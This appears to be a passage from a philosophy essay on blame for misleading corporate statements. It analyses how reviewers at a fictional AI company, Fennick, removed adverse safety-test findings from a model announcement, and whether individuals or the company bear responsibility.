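A person intends a false belief if she aims to cause it. She is reckless if she knows there is a serious risk of it and goes ahead without a good reason. She is negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a careful person in her position would have noticed. The three heads in "foreseen" are worse than reckless, because they expect the false belief rather than just risk it.

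The table covers the four people who handled the text in "separate rounds", as well as the executive in "designed".

| Person | What she knew | What she should have known | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal reviewer | Findings 7 and 8 were true | Communications might cut the other warnings | Slight negligence, growing with each announcement |
| Communications reviewer | Findings 9 and 10 were true but hard to follow | What readers would believe without them | Negligence |
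| Researcher who certified the text | The six sentences were true | Nothing more, unless she knew the other findings | None |
| Coordinator | Which four findings the teams had cut | No warnings were left | Slight negligence |
| Executive | Her rules would tend to remove bad news | Not needed, since she aimed at the result | Intent |

The legal reviewer can say that her edits left readers with two warnings, but this is only a partial defence, because neither mentions the permission check or the sandbox. Even if communications had cut nothing, the hospital wouldn't have learned about the problem that later harmed its patients. She could have suggested a sentence saying that the tests found some security problems, without details that a plaintiff could use.

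The communications reviewer has less of an excuse, since her job is to think about what lay readers understand. She noticed that they wouldn't follow finding 9, but she deleted it when she could have rewritten it.

The researcher correctly answered the only question anyone asked her. The adverse findings came last in the draft, so her spreadsheet ran from 1 to 6 with no gap in the numbering to alert her. If she had worked on the tests herself and remembered the sandbox incident, she should have asked why it was missing.

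The coordinator was the only person who saw every deletion. Although the rules didn't allow her to restore a sentence, she could have sent an email about the deletions. But she had a deadline, and everyone treated her job as clerical. If she suspected that the text would mislead people and sent it on anyway, she was reckless.

The executive in "designed" never saw the Wren announcement, but this doesn't excuse her. Someone who turns a road sign round intends to send drivers the wrong way, even if she never finds out who they are. List names three roles in which individuals can be responsible for what a group does: carrying out its actions, authorising them, and designing the organisation. The executive had a design role. Salviato also holds the people who design and perpetuate corporate structures responsible.

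People with better motives can also be at fault. Somebody must have written the merging rule in "separate rounds", probably to save time, and was negligent if they never considered how it would affect the reporting of bad news. In "kept because it works", nobody designed the filter, but managers kept it for years. Those who could have changed it but never checked its effects were negligent.

In "left uncorrected", the people who read the newspaper articles have a new decision to make about whether to correct the mistake. If the press officer is responsible for correcting mistakes and knows that this one is dangerous, she knowingly leaves readers with a false belief by not correcting it. A researcher who assumes the press office will deal with it is negligent at most.

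### What blaming the company adds

In "separate rounds", the individual faults are small compared with what happened to the hospital's patients. But Fennick itself made a mistake by publishing safety claims without assigning anyone to check what readers would believe. That check would have been missing even if every reviewer had done her job carefully. If Fennick meets Pettit's conditions, we can blame it for negligence, which is a much milder charge than deceit and doesn't require anyone to have intended the result.

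One objection is that only the people can be blamed. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that a core argument for treating companies as separate moral agents rests on a mistake deriving from the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. A pile of feathers can weigh ten kilos although no feather does, but the pile isn't something separate from the feathers. Likewise, Fennick can have misled its readers although no one employee did, without there being an extra agent to blame. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that defenders of corporate moral agency too often rely on fictions, poor analogies and the usefulness of the idea.

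List replies, drawing on the philosopher Virginia Held, that an organised group also has a method by which its members decide, which a pile of feathers lacks. If Fennick changed its merging rule, the same people would produce a different announcement. Velasquez could answer that people write and keep the rules, so we should blame them. This answer works well in "designed", but less well if a sensible manager wrote the rule and retired years ago, and everyone since has had good reason to think that someone else was checking the text.

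Punishing a company also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Hasnas (2012) accepts attributing moral responsibility to companies only if this doesn't authorise punishing them as collective entities. If Fennick pays a large fine, shareholders bear the cost, and employees perhaps lose their bonuses, although most of them had nothing to do with the announcement. People may also informally blame those who did nothing wrong. In a Wharton Magazine discussion of Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one speaker says that a local dealer who knew nothing about the deception is probably not morally responsible, but many people would assume that anyone associated with the company must be.

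However, a company can answer for a mistake without being punished. Fennick can publish a correction, compensate the hospital and change its review process. Suppose the misleading announcement brought in $3 million of extra profit. If Fennick pays that $3 million to customers it harmed, its shareholders as a group are no worse off than if readers had known the truth. A $10 million court fine on top of that would be punishment, and Hasnas's objection would apply. Defenders of such fines can say that sending a person to prison also hurts innocent people, such as her children. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the children don't serve part of the sentence.

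Lackey worries that people use talk about groups to avoid blame. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) describes two of Lackey's examples. Volkswagen blamed its emissions fraud on "a couple of software engineers", which protected the company. National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted full responsibility as a company and denied that any employee deserved blame. The executive in the "designed" example would probably welcome it if Fennick took the blame as a company in the same way.

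Hyska adds the example of a drug company whose spokesperson, who hasn't seen its confidential tests, tells reporters that an opioid pill is safe even if crushed. The board knows that it isn't. An executive has deliberately kept the spokesperson uninformed, and the board unaware of what the spokesperson would say, so that nobody can accuse the company of intending to deceive. If a company intends only what its members intend, the plan succeeds. Hyska thinks Lackey therefore needs a theory on which a company can intend something that few of its members know about, although such a theory fits badly with other parts of Lackey's view.

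Even if the plan protects the company, it doesn't protect the executive, who can be blamed directly. Blaming a company also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's blame. If a babysitter falls asleep and the agency that sent her never checked her references, blaming the agency doesn't excuse the babysitter. List also holds that individuals can be responsible for their roles while the group is responsible for its action. When Fennick "takes full responsibility", we can still ask which decisions went wrong and who made them.

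### Holding a company responsible before it is ready

Fennick might reply that it couldn't judge what was at stake, because it had no procedure for considering what readers would believe. Even if this is true, Pettit thinks we can hold groups responsible before they are fully able to act responsibly, as parents often do with teenagers, because doing so helps them develop that ability. If Fennick's staff know that outsiders will blame the company for misleading statements, they have a reason to create the procedure it lacks.

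Blaming an agent for something it wasn't yet able to do may seem unfair, but less so when the agent is a company rather than a teenager. As List argues, a company has no conscious experience, so blame can't make it suffer. Blame can still hurt its employees, which is a reason to blame the company for the missing check rather than call everyone there a liar. Salviato defends, on practical grounds, treating companies as responsible even though they aren't genuine agents.

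But blaming Fennick afterwards doesn't help the first hospital. List suggests that before companies in high-stakes settings receive a licence, they should have to show that they are organised to act responsibly. If the ferry company couldn't have met this standard, it should not have been allowed to carry passengers. An AI company might similarly have to show who checks what its safety announcements lead people to believe.

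The most obvious change for Fennick is to make one person answer for the overall impression. A theorem in *Voids or Fragmentation* supports this. Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of an outcome. At Fennick, legal might be responsible for the missing warnings about security, and communications for those about monitoring and testing. Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a "dictator", someone who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do.

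This is a good reason to put up with some fragmentation in politics, but for a one-page announcement it may be a good reason to appoint an editor. An editor who can only block a text isn't a dictator in this sense, because she can't put finding 10 back. But if a misleading text came out, there would at least be someone whose job was to stop it and who could have done so.

Without the full draft and enough time to read it, the editor would mainly be a scapegoat. She also needs the power to restore and rewrite sentences, and any manager who overrules her should answer for the result. Because she will have read all ten findings, it would also help to ask a few dozen people who have read only the announcement whether they think the tests found a serious problem.

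### After someone tells the company

Suppose the hospital's lawyer sends Fennick a survey showing that 70 of 100 customers who read the Wren announcement thought the tests had found no serious problem. Fennick thanks her, doesn't change its review, and six months later announces its next model with the bad news removed again.

Fennick can no longer say that it didn't expect to mislead anyone. The new announcement is like the "foreseen" case, because the company has good evidence of what readers will believe and could easily prevent it. If accepting a foreseen false belief counts as intending it, Fennick intends to mislead its readers. If a company intends only what it aims at, Fennick can still deny this, but only in the sense that it would have been content if readers had guessed the truth.

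Whether even this is true depends on why Fennick keeps the review. If its managers keep it because replacing it would be expensive, they accept the false belief as a side effect. If they learn from the survey that the false belief has been driving sales, and keep the review for that reason, they are now aiming at the false belief. Keeping the review because it works is then much more like designing it to mislead, although nobody has changed a rule.

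Fennick might honestly doubt the survey. Perhaps customers say the same about every AI company, including those that publish all their bad news. That would justify running a better survey, but not doing nothing. Fennick may also need time to change its procedures. Meanwhile, it could add a sentence telling readers that the tests found problems the announcement doesn't describe. Anthropic did something similar in August 2026, when it published its own model's criticism that part of a risk report was too reassuring.

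Who receives the survey also matters. If a temporary worker on the support desk deletes the email, we can hardly say that Fennick knows about the survey. If the survey reaches someone responsible for announcements, it becomes part of what Hormio calls the company's operating knowledge. Fennick can't escape responsibility by sending all such complaints to an inbox nobody reads. A manager who set up the inbox for that purpose would be wilfully blind, much like the executive in Hyska's example.

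The survey also changes what we can expect of individuals. Once the legal reviewer has read it, she can't assume that the communications team will leave some warnings in, and she is reckless if she makes the same cuts without asking. The researcher who certifies the next six sentences should ask what else was in the draft. If her manager tells her it's none of her business, the manager bears most of the blame.
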